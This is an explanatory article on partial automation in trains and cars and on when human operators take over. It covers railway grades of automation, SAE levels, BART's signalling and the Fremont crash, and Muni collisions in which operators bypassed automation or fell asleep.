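# Partial automation in trains, self-parking cars and docking vehicles, and when a human operator must take over

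## How driving is divided between a person and a machine

In partial automation, a machine continuously performs part of a driving task while a person performs or supervises the rest. Some metro trains have run this way for decades, many cars now park this way, and some ships, spacecraft and buses dock with similar help. The operator is the person responsible for the vehicle, who may be aboard, beside it or in a control room.

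On BART, the Bay Area Rapid Transit system around San Francisco, the operator starts a run by setting a knob to the number of cars in the train, and then has little driving to do. Streetsblog San Francisco's *Eyes in the Cab* (2019) describes a ride in which computers positioned the train at each platform and the doors opened automatically. The operator checked that it was safe to leave and pushed a button to close the doors. The train then drove itself to the next station, at up to 80 miles an hour on some runs.

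A driver using a steering-only parking assistant has a different share of the work. She stops beside a gap at the kerb, switches the feature on and lets go of the wheel. The car steers itself as it backs in, while she works the accelerator and brake and watches for obstacles. She therefore controls the speed, which the BART operator leaves to the train while handling the doors. Both vehicles are "partly automated", but listing the tasks done by the person and the machine is more informative than that label.

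### The tasks, and the railway scale

A person or a machine has to keep the vehicle on a safe route and at a safe distance from others, hold its speed under a limit, work the motor and brakes, steer, watch for obstacles, look after doors and passengers, and deal with failures. Railways grade automation by which of these tasks each one does. *Grade of Automation*, from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), defines a grade of automation (GoA) as the result of sharing responsibility for basic functions between staff and system. The table below follows the division in *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) and adds a row for steering, which is done by the rails at every grade.

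| Task | GoA 0 (on sight) | GoA 1 (manual, with protection) | GoA 2 (semi-automated) | GoA 3 (driverless) | GoA 4 (unattended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route and distance | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Keeping under the speed limit | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Motor and brakes | Person | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Steering | Rails | Rails | Rails | Rails | Rails |
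| Watching for obstacles | Person | Person | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Doors and passengers | Person | Person | Person | Person | Machine |
| Failures and emergencies | Person | Person | Person | Person | Machine |

The machine here is several separate systems. Interlocking, the signalling logic behind the first row, permits only routes that do not conflict. Automatic train protection (ATP) enforces speed limits and the distance between trains. Automatic train operation (ATO) accelerates, brakes and stops the train at stations, within the limits that ATP enforces. ERA's (2024) requirements for ATO on European main lines state that ATO is not safety critical and assign any safety duties to other systems. If ATP is working, an ATO error such as stopping a train two metres short of its mark is therefore mostly an inconvenience.

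BART belongs at GoA 2. Computers control the motor and brakes, while the operator, according to BART's *Train Operator* job description, watches for hazards on the track, on the platforms and on the train, deals with door problems, and acts in emergencies. BART's *Join us in celebrating Transit Driver Appreciation Day* says that when there is a routing problem, operators climb down onto the track, walk to the switch and crank it into place by hand. BART fits the table well but not perfectly, because its doors open automatically and the operator only closes them, a split that a single table cell may not show.

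*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) notes that engineers developed the grades of automation (GoA) long after the first GoA 2 and GoA 3 systems were running. The scale began with UITP, the international association of public transport, and passed to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It had four grades, and the current metro standard (IEC, 2025) still runs from GoA 1 to GoA 4. Only some versions add GoA 0, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Future issues and challenges*. UITP's *Automated metros* gives the example of a tram driven by sight alone in street traffic.

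The steps between grades of automation (GoA) are also unequal. IEB Media (2025), a trade publisher, calls the jump from GoA 1 to GoA 2 by far the largest because of the amount of automation it takes. That seems doubtful for main lines, where a few projects have already reached GoA 2 but the higher grades still need development, according to Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research body. After GoA 2, the next task to hand over is watching for obstacles. Hunter and colleagues also focused mainly on this task in their study of a proposed GoA 4 light railway in Berlin, which was still hypothetical when they wrote.

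### The scale for cars

The usual scale for road vehicles has six levels and comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering association SAE International wrote with the standards body ISO. The same list of tasks can describe these levels.

At SAE level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the machine either steers or controls the speed, and the driver does the other. At level 2 the machine does both, but the driver still has to watch for obstacles and correct the machine's mistakes. At level 3 the machine also watches for obstacles. The person may look away, but has to take over when alerted or when something on the vehicle obviously breaks. At level 4 the machine also deals with failures, stopping the car if necessary, and nobody needs to be ready to take over.

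Levels 1 to 4 apply only in the conditions for which the maker designed the feature, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or places. SAE International calls these conditions the operational design domain. A level 5 system has no such restriction and could drive wherever a typically skilled person could.

The machine's contribution must also be sustained to raise a car above level 0. Automatic emergency braking acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's job, so a car with only that feature is at level 0. A car with only ordinary cruise control is also at level 0, because the system holds a speed without reacting to the traffic ahead.

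Parking features turn up at three different levels:

- Steering-only parking is level 1, because the driver keeps the pedals.
- Parking in which the car both steers and controls its speed is level 2, as long as a driver supervises. In one version the driver stands outside the car and holds down a button on the key fob.
- Driverless valet parking is level 4. The user gets out near the car park and sends the car off to a space.

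Where a person sits therefore does not determine whether they are driving. In SAE International's terms, the person on the pavement with the key fob is a driver and has to watch the car's path, while a person behind the wheel on a motorway is a passenger if a level 4 feature is in charge. According to SAE's chart, which Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) reproduces, a person using level 1 or 2 features is driving even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering.

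A level describes a feature while it is in use, not a whole vehicle. The same car might offer adaptive cruise control (which keeps a distance from the car in front) at level 1, motorway assistance at level 2, a traffic-jam feature at level 3 and valet parking at level 4. With all of them off, it runs at level 0. The phrase "a level 2 car" is therefore imprecise, and at best refers to the highest level the car can offer. The same applies to trains. RailPAC's *eNewsletter for September 23, 2013* (2013) mentions that BART operators drive by hand at slow speed in the yards, so GoA 2 describes a BART train only when it is out on the line.

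A level also reflects the intention of the manufacturer, which assigns it. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. If the person in a level 3 car falls asleep, the feature is still level 3 and that person is still supposed to respond. Whether people can stay attentive enough to perform their assigned role is a separate empirical question, and it is one source of criticism of such levels.

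### Where the two scales part

GoA 2 for trains is nearly equivalent to level 2 for cars, though the two scales do not match number for number. In both, the machine moves the vehicle and the person watches for obstacles. But a GoA 2 train also has automatic train protection (ATP), which guards against collisions with other trains whether or not the operator is paying attention. A car parking at level 2 may have emergency braking, but under SAE International's definition the driver must still catch what the feature misses.

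The other GoA grades match SAE levels less closely. A GoA 1 train has a person at the controls and equipment that steps in when the train goes too fast. Under SAE's scheme, that looks more like level 0 with a good safety system than level 1, because the equipment does not do the driving. GoA 3 has no clear SAE counterpart. The machine monitors the track without help, as at levels 3 and 4, but a staff member on board still works the doors and handles emergencies. That person need not sit at the controls, whereas the typical level 3 user sits in the driver's seat and may have only seconds to respond.

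The railway and road scales differ partly because they cover different tasks. Trains don't need steering, so the railway scale omits it, while the road scale doesn't cover door operation. SAE International excludes vehicles that run only on rails from its definitions, although it mentions people movers and airport shuttles on enclosed courses as level 4 systems that have existed for decades. These systems can reach that level largely because their courses are physically separated.

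The scales also differ in how strictly people apply them. SAE International does not allow fractional levels such as 2.5, but trains on Japan's Kashii Line run at "GoA 2.5". An attendant who is not a driver rides in the front cab, watches for obstacles and can make an emergency stop.

### Four ways a person can be involved

Neither scale describes in much detail what the person is doing from moment to moment. There are roughly four possibilities, and a useful way to distinguish them is by what happens if the person does nothing.

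The person may do part of the task, such as working the pedals while the car steers into a parking space. If she does nothing, she will quickly notice that her part isn't getting done. This is the most ordinary way to share the task, and probably the easiest for a driver to understand.

Alternatively, the person approves an action before the machine carries it out. SAE International gives the example of a level 4 vehicle that detects an object in its lane and stops. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle waits until it gets an answer, so inaction causes delay. Requiring a person to approve every action would cause much more. The BART door button is somewhat similar, since pressing it amounts to judging that the train may leave.

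Watching with the power to stop the machine is different, because the machine normally carries on if the person does nothing, even when it is making a mistake. A driver at level 2 is in this position, as is the BART operator looking down the track between stations. Designers can reverse this default. With the key-fob version of level 2 parking, the car moves only while the driver holds the button, so it stops if the driver lets go because a dog has run into its path, or drops the fob by accident.

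In some systems, the person can attend to something else until the machine reaches its limit and alerts them. SAE International distinguishes this role from monitoring by pointing out that someone can hear a fire alarm without having monitored it. A level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after its alert. If nobody responds, some vehicles will then stop in their lane and switch on the hazard lights, but level 3 does not guarantee this.

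One operator can fill several of these roles in a single trip. On BART, the same person closes the doors, watches the track and goes out to find the fault when a car breaks down.

### Override, takeover, degraded mode and safe state

An override is an action by the operator that stops or replaces what the automation is doing. BART trains receive automatic orders on how long to keep their doors open at a station, but BART says operators can manually override the door controls if necessary. The override may last only seconds, with the automation running the rest of the trip.

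In a takeover, control passes from the machine to a person, either because an alert prompts it or because the person decides to take control. For example, if a level 3 traffic-jam feature reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, it issues an alert, and the person in the driver's seat takes the wheel and drives around the wreck. An override can begin a takeover but doesn't always lead to one. For instance, letting go of a key-fob button stops a car without putting anyone at the wheel.

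Degraded mode is a slower or more restricted way of running, used when part of the automation has failed. If a faulty brake pulls a level 4 car to one side, the system itself can correct the car's position and continue in what engineers call limp-home mode, with limits on its speed or movement, until it can stop. On BART, the operator drives instead, using a manual throttle on sections of track where the automation is down.

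A safe state is a condition, usually standing still, in which the vehicle can wait without danger. The standard railway example is a stopped train, which Athar and colleagues cite as the kind of conservative state that fail-safe equipment falls back on. SAE International's nearest term is "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash but may not eliminate it. A car stopped on the hard shoulder is fairly safe, but one stopped in a live motorway lane also meets the definition, even though waiting there is dangerous.

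## How a BART train drives itself and what its operator does

Automatic train control, rather than anyone in the cab, normally works a BART train's throttle and brakes between stations. It uses equipment on the cars, along the track and in a central computer facility. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automatic Train Control in Rail Rapid Transit* (1976), a study for the US Congress that covered BART, divides automatic train control into automatic train protection (ATP), automatic train operation (ATO), supervision and communication. Supervision sets routes and keeps trains to the timetable, and communication links the parts.

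BART (2026) describes its present equipment as a 50-year-old fixed-block system. Such a system divides the track into lengths, or blocks, whose ends never move, and locates a train only by the block it is in.

### Detecting trains and setting their speed

A track circuit in each block detects whether a train is present. In the simplest kind, a battery at one end sends current along one rail, through a relay (an electrically operated switch) at the other end, and back along the other rail. While the block is empty, the current holds the relay in position. When a train enters, its steel wheels and axles connect the two rails, most of the current takes that shorter path, and the relay drops, so the signalling treats the block as occupied. On electric railways, the rails often also carry return current from the motors, so engineers apply the same principle but replace the battery with coded or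 alternating signals that the detector can distinguish from motor current.

A flat battery, a loose wire or a broken rail will usually make the relay drop too. These common faults therefore make an empty block look occupied, which delays trains but doesn't endanger them. Engineers call equipment that fails this way fail-safe. The opposite fault is dangerous. Rust or dirt can prevent good contact between wheels and rails, which makes an occupied block look empty.

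Trackside equipment then sets a speed for each block according to how much clear track lies ahead of it. The calculation depends on braking distance. A train braking at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop, and averages half its starting speed while it does so. The distance it covers is therefore

d = v²/(2a)

At a braking rate of 1 m/s², a round figure for metro trains, the train takes about 640 m and 36 seconds to stop from 80 mph (35.8 m/s). From 25 mph (11.2 m/s), it takes about 62 m. At 80 mph the train is only about three times as fast, but it takes about ten times as far to stop because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

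If the blocks were all 200 m long, the formula would give these limits for a train entering the first clear block:

| Clear blocks ahead | Clear distance | Highest speed from which the train can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 m | 45 mph |
| 2 | 400 m | 63 mph |
| 3 | 600 m | 77 mph |
| 4 | 800 m | 89 mph, so the line's own limit of 80 mph applies |

Real limits have to be lower than these, since rails can be slippery and equipment takes time to respond.

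The speed command travels through the rails as a coded signal. Coils ahead of the train's first axle pick up the signal, and equipment on the car decodes it. ATP compares the resulting limit with the train's actual speed, which it measures from the turning of the wheels. If the train is going too fast, ATP cuts the power and applies the brakes. If no readable command arrives, for example because a transmitter has failed, ATP treats the limit as zero and stops the train.

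### Reaching the platform on time

ATO drives the train within the ATP limit, adding power when the train is below its target speed and braking when it is above. For a station stop, ATO also needs the distance to the stopping point, which a marker at a known place on the track can supply. It can then use the braking formula to calculate the right speed with *x* metres left, which is √(2*ax*). At a braking rate *a* of 1 m/s², that gives about 50 mph at 250 m, 25 mph at 62 m and 10 mph at 10 m. ATO brakes harder if the train is above this speed and eases off if it is below. Train length presumably matters too, because short and long trains must stop with their front ends in different places if both are to sit in the middle of the platform. That would explain why the operator sets the number of cars before leaving.

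A train could make this trip safely with track circuits, ATP and ATO alone, but it might arrive at the wrong time or on the wrong line. Central supervision mainly keeps trains on time. It chooses each train's route, decides which train goes first where lines merge, and adjusts how long trains wait at platforms. The interlocking does not set a route that conflicts with another train's, even if the central computer requests it.

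Train control technicians, whom passengers rarely see, keep all this equipment working. In an undated article, BART describes an afternoon when the equipment that sends routing information to trains north of Fremont stopped transmitting. Technicians found a bad fuse and replaced it in less than half an hour, before the evening rush. BART had 88 train control technicians at the time and wanted 24 more.

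### Why eyesight cannot keep trains apart

An operator can prevent a collision by sight only if they see the train ahead from further away than the braking distance. At 80 mph, the train needs 640 m to brake, and it travels another 36 m for every second the operator spends noticing and deciding. Even with harder braking, at 1.5 m/s², it needs about 430 m to stop.

Tunnels and curves often prevent an operator from seeing far enough ahead to stop in time. On a curve of radius *R*, with a wall on the inside at distance *m* from the centre of the track, the longest line of sight is roughly √(8*Rm*). For a radius of 300 m and a wall 2 m away, this is 69 m. A train braking at 1 m/s² can stop within that distance only if it is going about 26 mph or slower. An operator could therefore reasonably drive through this curve on sight at 25 mph, but not at 80 mph, when the train would need about 640 m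 to stop. Even on straight track in daylight, it is hard to tell whether a train that far away is moving or standing still.

A railway with fast, frequent trains therefore has to automate the spacing between them. According to *A Comparable Systems Analysis of San Francisco's BART* (Hickman, 1994), BART's planners aimed for trains 90 seconds apart with top speeds of 80 mph, and proposed automatic train control as one of the technologies for achieving this.

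The track circuits detect trains but not people. In October 2013 a BART train killed two track workers. Insurance Journal (2013) reported that a federal investigator found that flattening on the wheels came from the operator's use of the emergency brake. The control center had let the workers onto the track under a procedure called "simple approval", which made them responsible for their own safety, with one of them acting as lookout. The day after the accident, BART began requiring trains to stop short of work areas, go around them, or pass at under 27 mph, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Accident Prompts BART to Suspend 'Simple Approval' Practice* (2013). A train braking at 1 m/s² from 27 mph stops in about 73 m, which may give a lookout and an operator enough room to prevent a collision.

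### The operator's work

Much of the operator's job is noticing what the automation cannot detect. Operators watch the doors, track and platforms, and monitor the console and radio, according to BART. They report any hazard to the control center and take any corrective action needed.

Damian Lacey, the operator whom Streetsblog San Francisco accompanied in 2019, kept his hand on the emergency brake, a large red button, whenever the train entered a station or he saw a possible hazard. He had once braked for a man who jumped onto the track under Market Street to fetch something he had dropped. Another time, a passenger threw a satchel into the closing doors to hold the train, and its strap caught. Lacey stopped the train before it could drag the passenger along the platform. He also stopped for a dog whose leash had caught in a door.

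The braking formula helps explain why a person can do this part of the job well. A train that has been pulling away at 1 m/s² for two seconds is moving at only 4.5 mph and can stop within about 2 m, so an alert operator at a platform has a fair chance of preventing an injury. At 80 mph, the same operator may only slow the train before it hits. Lacey is describing his own successes, though, so his stories don't show how often operators miss such things.

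Operators also announce stations, transfers and delays, answer passengers' questions, and keep logs. When equipment fails, they report the fault and work with technicians to isolate it. Streetsblog San Francisco reports that on the newer cars, an indicator shows what the problem is and where, and the operator can see inside each car by camera when someone presses an emergency button. In a serious emergency, the operator may have to evacuate the train, give first aid or use a fire extinguisher. BART therefore requires applicants to be physically able to step over the high-voltage third rail and walk along the tracks.

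Operators drive by hand in the yards, on test tracks and through washing facilities, following directions from a tower. BART's hiring requirements reflect how little of the job is driving. Applicants need three years of experience with the general public but don't need any with trains. In *Meet the Fleet*, Jordan describes a training simulator in which instructors can drop a tree in front of the train or fill a tunnel with smoke, situations an operator might otherwise first face with passengers aboard.

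BART still broadly works this way, although some details have probably changed. The job description dates from 2008, and Lacey was driving one of the old cars, which left the regular timetable in September 2023, according to Mass Transit's *BART achieves highest quarterly passenger on-time performance since 2014* (2026). In the first three months of 2026, 94.4 percent of BART passengers arrived on time. Mass Transit attributes much of this to the new cars, which break down far less often, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the signalling or the operators perform.

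### The Fremont crash of October 1972

BART opened its first section, between Oakland and Fremont, on September 11, 1972. On October 2, a train failed to stop at Fremont, the end of the line, and hit a sandpile placed beyond the station to catch overrunning trains. Friedlander (1975), in *Fixing BART*, attributes the failure to a crystal oscillator in the ATO equipment, which produced the wrong speed command. An archived version of Wikipedia's *Bay Area Rapid Transit* instead reports that the train ran off the end of the elevated track and fell to the ground, injuring four people. No one appears to have died.

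A crystal oscillator keeps an electronic circuit running at a steady frequency. When it fails, it may run at the wrong frequency rather than stop, and the circuit may then produce a command that looks valid. A relay in a track circuit, by contrast, usually fails in a way that stops trains. The train should have stopped if the speed command had disappeared, but it received a wrong command instead.

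Separate automatic train protection (ATP) is supposed to make a fault in automatic train operation (ATO) harmless. But ATP can only enforce the speed limit it receives, and if the same wrong figure is used as both the target speed and the limit, the train will appear to be within the limit. Whatever protection BART had at Fremont evidently wasn't independent enough of the faulty part to stop the train in time.

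The operator was the remaining safeguard. The Office of Technology Assessment assigns people in such systems the role of "ultimate safety backup". To illustrate how little time a backup can have, though not to reconstruct the Fremont run, suppose a train approaching a terminus at 50 mph should start braking at 1 m/s² when it is 250 m from the stopping point, but doesn't. If the operator takes three seconds to be sure that something is wrong and then brakes at the same rate, the train passes the stopping point at about 26 mph. If the operator instead uses an emergency brake that is 50% stronger, the train stops just in time after the same delay, and the operator could have waited almost four seconds. A false command to speed up would leave the operator less time.

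So the operator could stop the train, but only by distrusting it almost as soon as it went wrong, because a slightly late brake application looks like a normal approach for the first second or two. A console that clearly showed the train was following the wrong command would help. Hickman later studied BART and concluded that designers of automated vehicles should pay close attention to what information drivers receive, especially after a failure. He also found severe limits on what both the automation and the operators could do in BART's early service.

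#### The engineers who had warned

Three BART engineers had been objecting to the development of the train control system for some time. Unger tells their story in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, drawing on letters, memos and reports. Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, had spent ten months with the Westinghouse group developing the system, and wrote critical memos to his superiors from April 1969. In one report he predicted that failures in the full system would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Blankenzee, a programmer, raised similar concerns and was warned not to become a troublemaker. Bruder, an electrical engineer in another department, thought that BART and its consultants were supervising the installation and testing unprofessionally.

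In late 1971 the three took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board, who made the dispute public. The board heard the criticisms in February 1972 and voted by a large majority to support management. On March 3, BART told the three to resign or be fired. They refused, and BART fired them without giving written reasons.

The engineers identified that nobody was adequately checking how the system was being put together, and an organization with that weakness could miss many different faults, including the one at Fremont. The evidence doesn't quite show that they predicted the crash itself. Unger claims that later investigations confirmed their concerns "in general outline", but his account doesn't include a specific warning about the oscillator. Hjortsvang's figure also concerned failures that would stop trains, whereas the failure at Fremont kept one going.

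The three sued BART for $885,000 and settled for a reported $75,000 in 1975. Their professional body, the IEEE, had filed a brief arguing that an engineer's employment contract includes a duty to protect the public. They had weakened their case by falsely denying to management that they were behind Helix's intervention.

#### What changed afterwards

The crash led to several investigations. A report to the California legislature by A. A. Post in November 1972 found that the project had been mismanaged, and a panel of three engineers reported to a state senate committee the following January. According to Friedlander's *Bigger bugs in Bart?*, the research organization Battelle also found potentially unsafe conditions in the train detection system that could arise when several circuits failed at once. This problem was separate from the oscillator fault and arguably worse, because a train that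 the system fails to detect can be hit from behind.

After this, BART could not rely on its automation alone. Unger reported in 1973 that people were still ultimately controlling the trains in the traditional way. A "million-dollar" backup for ATP followed, which Friedlander attributes to the engineers' panel. One way to guard against trains disappearing from the detection system is to keep a block marked as occupied until the train appears in the next one, so that a single faulty circuit can't mark the track as clear while a train is still on it.

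Before BART opened, the California Public Utilities Commission had only part-time staff reviewing the system's safety. The commission held a hearing on the crash and had full-time reviewers from early 1973, according to the *Public Utilities Commission Review Rapid Transit report* (1977).

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, went further in its *Safety Methodology in Rail Rapid Transit System Development* (1973), recommending that transit systems abandon the concept of fail-safe design. The likely reason is that designers can't make every component fail harmlessly, and calling a system fail-safe may discourage them from asking what happens when a component fails in another way. A track circuit that fails towards "occupied" is still clearly better than one that doesn't. In place of the concept, the NTSB wanted systematic safety analysis, with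 someone responsible for safety from the earliest planning and a safety plan as a condition of federal grants.

Hickman attributes the early trouble more to management. BART chose a largely untested technology, specified what it should do but not much about its design, and then opened under political pressure before testing everything properly. Another $1 million or so of equipment would not have solved that. BART's trains eventually became dependable, and Unger later judged the service very good, although maintenance remained a problem.

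### The new train control system

BART still uses fixed blocks in 2026, though it has been trying to replace them for more than 25 years. Harrar (1999), in *BART's AATC Program Will Revolutionize Train Control*, described a network of radios on trains and along the track that would let trains run closer together. By then, BART had been working on the network for more than five years.

The current project is communications-based train control (CBTC), which also relies on messages between trains and trackside equipment. The messages give each train's position more precisely than a block does, so the system can calculate a safe speed from the gap between trains. A fixed-block system must keep a whole block closed even if only the last metre of a train is still in it.

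The benefit is probably greatest near stations. A train takes about 8 seconds to cross a 300 m block at 80 mph, but 27 seconds at 25 mph. Fixed blocks therefore waste the most time when trains are slowly approaching or leaving a station, which is hard to avoid on a railway where trains stop at every station.

BART's *Train Control Modernization* gives the current limit through the tube under the bay as 24 trains an hour in each direction, or one every 150 seconds. CBTC should raise this to 28 in 2030 and 30 in 2032. Thirty trains an hour is one every two minutes, still longer than the 90 seconds the original planners wanted. In 2020, BART hired Hitachi Rail to design and build the system over about eleven years. Parts of the published plan date from around 2021, so its dates may have changed.

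BART has begun installing and testing CBTC on its tracks, but most of the work remains. In 2025, it completed and switched on its first CBTC installation in a mainline control room, at Millbrae. BART's *Quarterly Capital Programs & Projects Status Report* (2026) says that BART tested moving trains on three lines in early 2026 and began installation along the line serving San Francisco International Airport. By the end of March, BART had spent $634.6 million of an estimated $2.35 billion, or about 27 percent. Richmond Confidential's *Riders prepare for delays this weekend and next week* (2026) reported in July that crews were about to install nine miles of cable, which would delay passengers by up to 30 minutes.

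BART's stated reasons for the project are the need for more trains and the age of the equipment, not a change to the operator's job. Tracking trains more precisely won't detect a person on the track or a strap in a door, so someone or something will still have to watch for both.

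## What happens when a train's automation is switched off or fails

Some takeovers happen at the same place on every trip. On Muni Metro, San Francisco's light railway, trains drive themselves through the subway under downtown, and operators drive them along the streets beyond it. Operators also have to take over unexpectedly when a track circuit fails, an error message appears in the cab or rain makes the rails slippery.

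The danger of losing automation depends largely on which protections still work. If only automatic train operation (ATO) stops working, automatic train protection (ATP) still guards against speeding and collisions. If ATP also stops working, or never covered that stretch of track, only an attentive operator can keep the train from speeding or hitting another train.

### Muni's handover at the end of the subway

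Muni, run by the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), uses one train control system for both ATP and ATO. According to SFMTA's *Train Control Upgrade Project*, a train's computer connects to the system when the train enters the subway and disconnects when it leaves. The system communicates through loop cables, which SFMTA considers too delicate for streets, where other vehicles could damage them. In the subway, the system lets trains go faster than SFMTA would allow if people did all the driving.

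At West Portal station, where trains leave the subway for the streets of western San Francisco, the train automatically stops at the platform. The operator then turns a switch from automatic to street driving, pushes a lever forward for power, and drives out at no more than 5 mph until the train clears the automated track. The limit at the Duboce exit is 9 mph. These instructions come from Muni's 2008 training manual, as quoted in NTSB's *Railroad Accident Brief* on a 2009 collision.

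Handing over a train while it is standing still seems sensible. The operator doesn't have to react to anything and can leave the train where it is if they aren't ready.

If another train was still at the platform, the automation held the following train in the tunnel. Many operators, however, didn't wait for the platform to clear. If they could see enough room behind the first train, they switched off the automation and drove up behind it, which presumably saved time.

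An operator on the L line cut out the automation at 2:48:41 on the afternoon of July 18, 2009, and the train began to move three seconds later. He remembered reaching about 5 mph and then nothing until the impact. Seventeen seconds after it started moving, the train was going 23 mph. It hit the back of a K line train that was still at the platform, injuring 48 people and causing an estimated $4.5 million in damage. He had blacked out, probably because of a narrowed heart valve. Muni officials found the power lever pushed all the way forward, so evidently nothing had cut the power when he lost consciousness.

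The NTSB found that the automation had been working properly. If the operator had left it on, the train would have waited for the platform to clear, pulled in and stopped, whether or not he was conscious. The NTSB therefore named his early switch to manual as the probable cause. It also blamed Muni for failing to monitor and enforce its rule that operators get approval from the control center before changing modes.

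Muni had many chances to notice that operators were switching to manual before they reached the West Portal platform, as about 40 percent of them did. When an operator switched, the train's number on the control center's screens changed from black to yellow and then green, and an employee there told investigators that the practice was common. The L line operator had hit another train at West Portal in 2007, also with the automation cut out, and Muni had suspended him for five days. Three weeks before the 2009 collision, he passed a formal check of whether he followed the rules. Perhaps operators behaved differently when they knew an instructor was watching, although Muni also checked at least a fifth of them each year without telling them.

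The automation would never bring a train up to an occupied platform, so Muni could count how often operators had overridden it to do so. In the year before the collision, operators did this an average of 2,635 times a month, or about 87 times a day. They did it 11 times in the month afterwards and an average of 8 times a month over the next nine months. Muni had threatened to discipline or dismiss operators who broke the rule, but had not installed any new equipment. SFMTA also described hourly radio reminders and inspectors at the three places where trains change modes.

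The drop of more than 99 percent suggests that operators did not need the shortcut to keep trains moving. It also means that thousands of trips a month had run without the safeguard, despite the written rule. Muni kept no record of how many of these movements had permission, but control center employees confirmed that operators hadn't been asking for it.

### The speeding N-Judah train

Muni trains have no automation on the street. On the morning of September 24, 2025, an N-Judah train was heading downtown through the Sunset Tunnel, which is separate from the automated subway. KQED's *Video Appears to Show Muni Driver Asleep at Controls* describes footage in which the operator rests her head on the control board at a stop and, a few minutes later, appears to fall asleep as the train picks up speed. The train reached 50 mph just before leaving the tunnel. A curve in the track then threw passengers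 to one side, and the operator seemed to wake and pressed a button repeatedly.

The train ran through its stop at Duboce Avenue and Noe Street, slowed to about 25 mph before it reached the road, cut off a car and stopped about half a block later. It did not derail, but one passenger reportedly suffered a concussion, according to Trains' *Operator fatigue blamed for September high-speed incident on San Francisco Muni*.

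SFMTA concluded that operator fatigue was the cause and took the operator off driving duty. In the footage, she repeatedly says that the train wouldn't stop and that the emergency brake hadn't worked, but SFMTA found that the brakes had performed as designed. Her impression is weak evidence against that finding, because someone who has just woken up could easily mistake normal braking for brake failure. Even a train braking at 2 m/s², hard enough to throw standing passengers off balance, takes 11 seconds and 125 m to stop from 50 mph. However, SFMTA was judging its own equipment, and state regulators also opened an investigation.

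The train's brakes worked, but apparently nothing would apply them if the operator didn't. *Muni's Near-Disaster is About More than a Sleeping Train Operator* (Streetsblog San Francisco, 2025) argues that outside the subway, nothing prevents a sleepy or sick operator from causing a disaster. This is an opinion piece, but the claim fits SFMTA's own account of where its train control system is installed. Automatic train protection (ATP) in the Sunset Tunnel would have braked the train well before the curve.

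Streetsblog San Francisco compares the incident with a 2008 crash in Chatsworth, near Los Angeles, that killed 25 people. A commuter train operator who was texting ran a red signal and hit a freight train. Federal regulators then required passenger railroads to install positive train control, which stops a train before it can pass a red signal. The requirement did not cover Muni because states regulate light rail.

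SFMTA has been working with Siemens, which made the trains, on software to limit speeds in specific places. That would address the Sunset Tunnel, but it would do only half of what ATP does, since it wouldn't keep trains apart. On July 31, 2026, an L-Taraval train ran into the back of another one on the street near 47th Avenue and Wawona Street. Video shows the operator asleep or unconscious moments before the crash, according to Gazetteer SF's *Operator fatigue leads to another Muni train crash*. Nobody was hurt. SFMTA's initial finding was again fatigue, though a formal investigation is still under way. The agency has added rest time to operators' shifts and increased its random video reviews. A speed limit at selected curves would probably not have prevented this collision, because the train may have been going at a safe speed for the track but too fast to avoid the train in front.

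These incidents suggest that operators can lose alertness even when they are driving the train themselves. The N-Judah operator had been driving by hand on the street and had not recently taken over from the automation, which was due to start a few blocks further on. Two incidents are too few to show much about how often operators fall asleep, or whether they do so more in manual or automatic running, but giving operators more to do evidently does not reliably keep them awake.

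### Running BART by hand

BART's designers expected the automation to do nearly all the driving, and early operators were poorly equipped to take over from it. According to Hickman, trains under manual control in degraded mode were limited to 25 mph and had to stay much farther apart than usual. The speed limit makes some sense for a person driving on sight, who at 25 mph can just about stop within the distance they can see on a tight tunnel curve.

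According to Hickman, the cab's designers had also largely neglected to give operators information such as the location of a malfunction, the speed limit and which blocks were occupied. Operators presumably had to get these facts from the control center by radio. They needed them most when the automation was down and they had to drive. Tests before opening had already revealed the lack of displays, and had also shown trains running through stations at 50 mph when they should have stopped.

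Slow running in one place can delay a whole line. Suppose the signalling fails on a stretch of track, and controllers let only one train onto it at a time, at 25 mph (11.2 m/s). Each train has to cover the length of the stretch, *L* metres, plus its own length, say 200 m, before the next one may enter. If it takes another 30 seconds to confirm that the track is clear and tell the next operator to go, the time between trains is

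(*L* + 200)/11.2 + 30 seconds

This gives the following capacities:

| Length of slow stretch | Time between trains | Trains per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 137 s | 26 |
| 2 km | 226 s | 16 |
| 3 km | 316 s | 11 |
| 4 km | 405 s | 9 |

BART's tube under the bay can take 24 trains an hour in each direction when everything works. On a line that busy, a 1 km slow stretch would make each trip longer without reducing the number of trains per hour, but a 2 km stretch would cut that number by a third.

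Passengers would lose much more time to the queue than to the slow driving. Covering 2 km at 25 mph instead of 80 mph adds only about two minutes. But if 24 trains arrive in an hour and 16 get through, 8 are still waiting at the end of it. Even if technicians then fix the fault, trains go through every 150 seconds and new ones arrive just as often, so the queue does not shrink until the rush hour ends or controllers cancel some trains. Until then, each train that joins the queue waits about 20 minutes, so a one-hour fault can disrupt service for several hours.

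The long gaps between trains reduce the number of trains per hour more than the low speed does. If controllers could divide a 4 km stretch into two 2 km parts and be sure which part each train was in, they could run 16 trains an hour instead of 9 at the same speed. Better information for controllers and operators would therefore have helped BART recover from faults, even with manual trains still limited to 25 mph.

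### The track workers at Walnut Creek

Automation can also be dangerous when it works as designed, because nothing prompts the operator to take over. In January 1975, a BART train without passengers hit a maintenance vehicle in a fatal collision. Hickman reports that the train detection system could not detect maintenance vehicles, even though they used the same tracks as trains.

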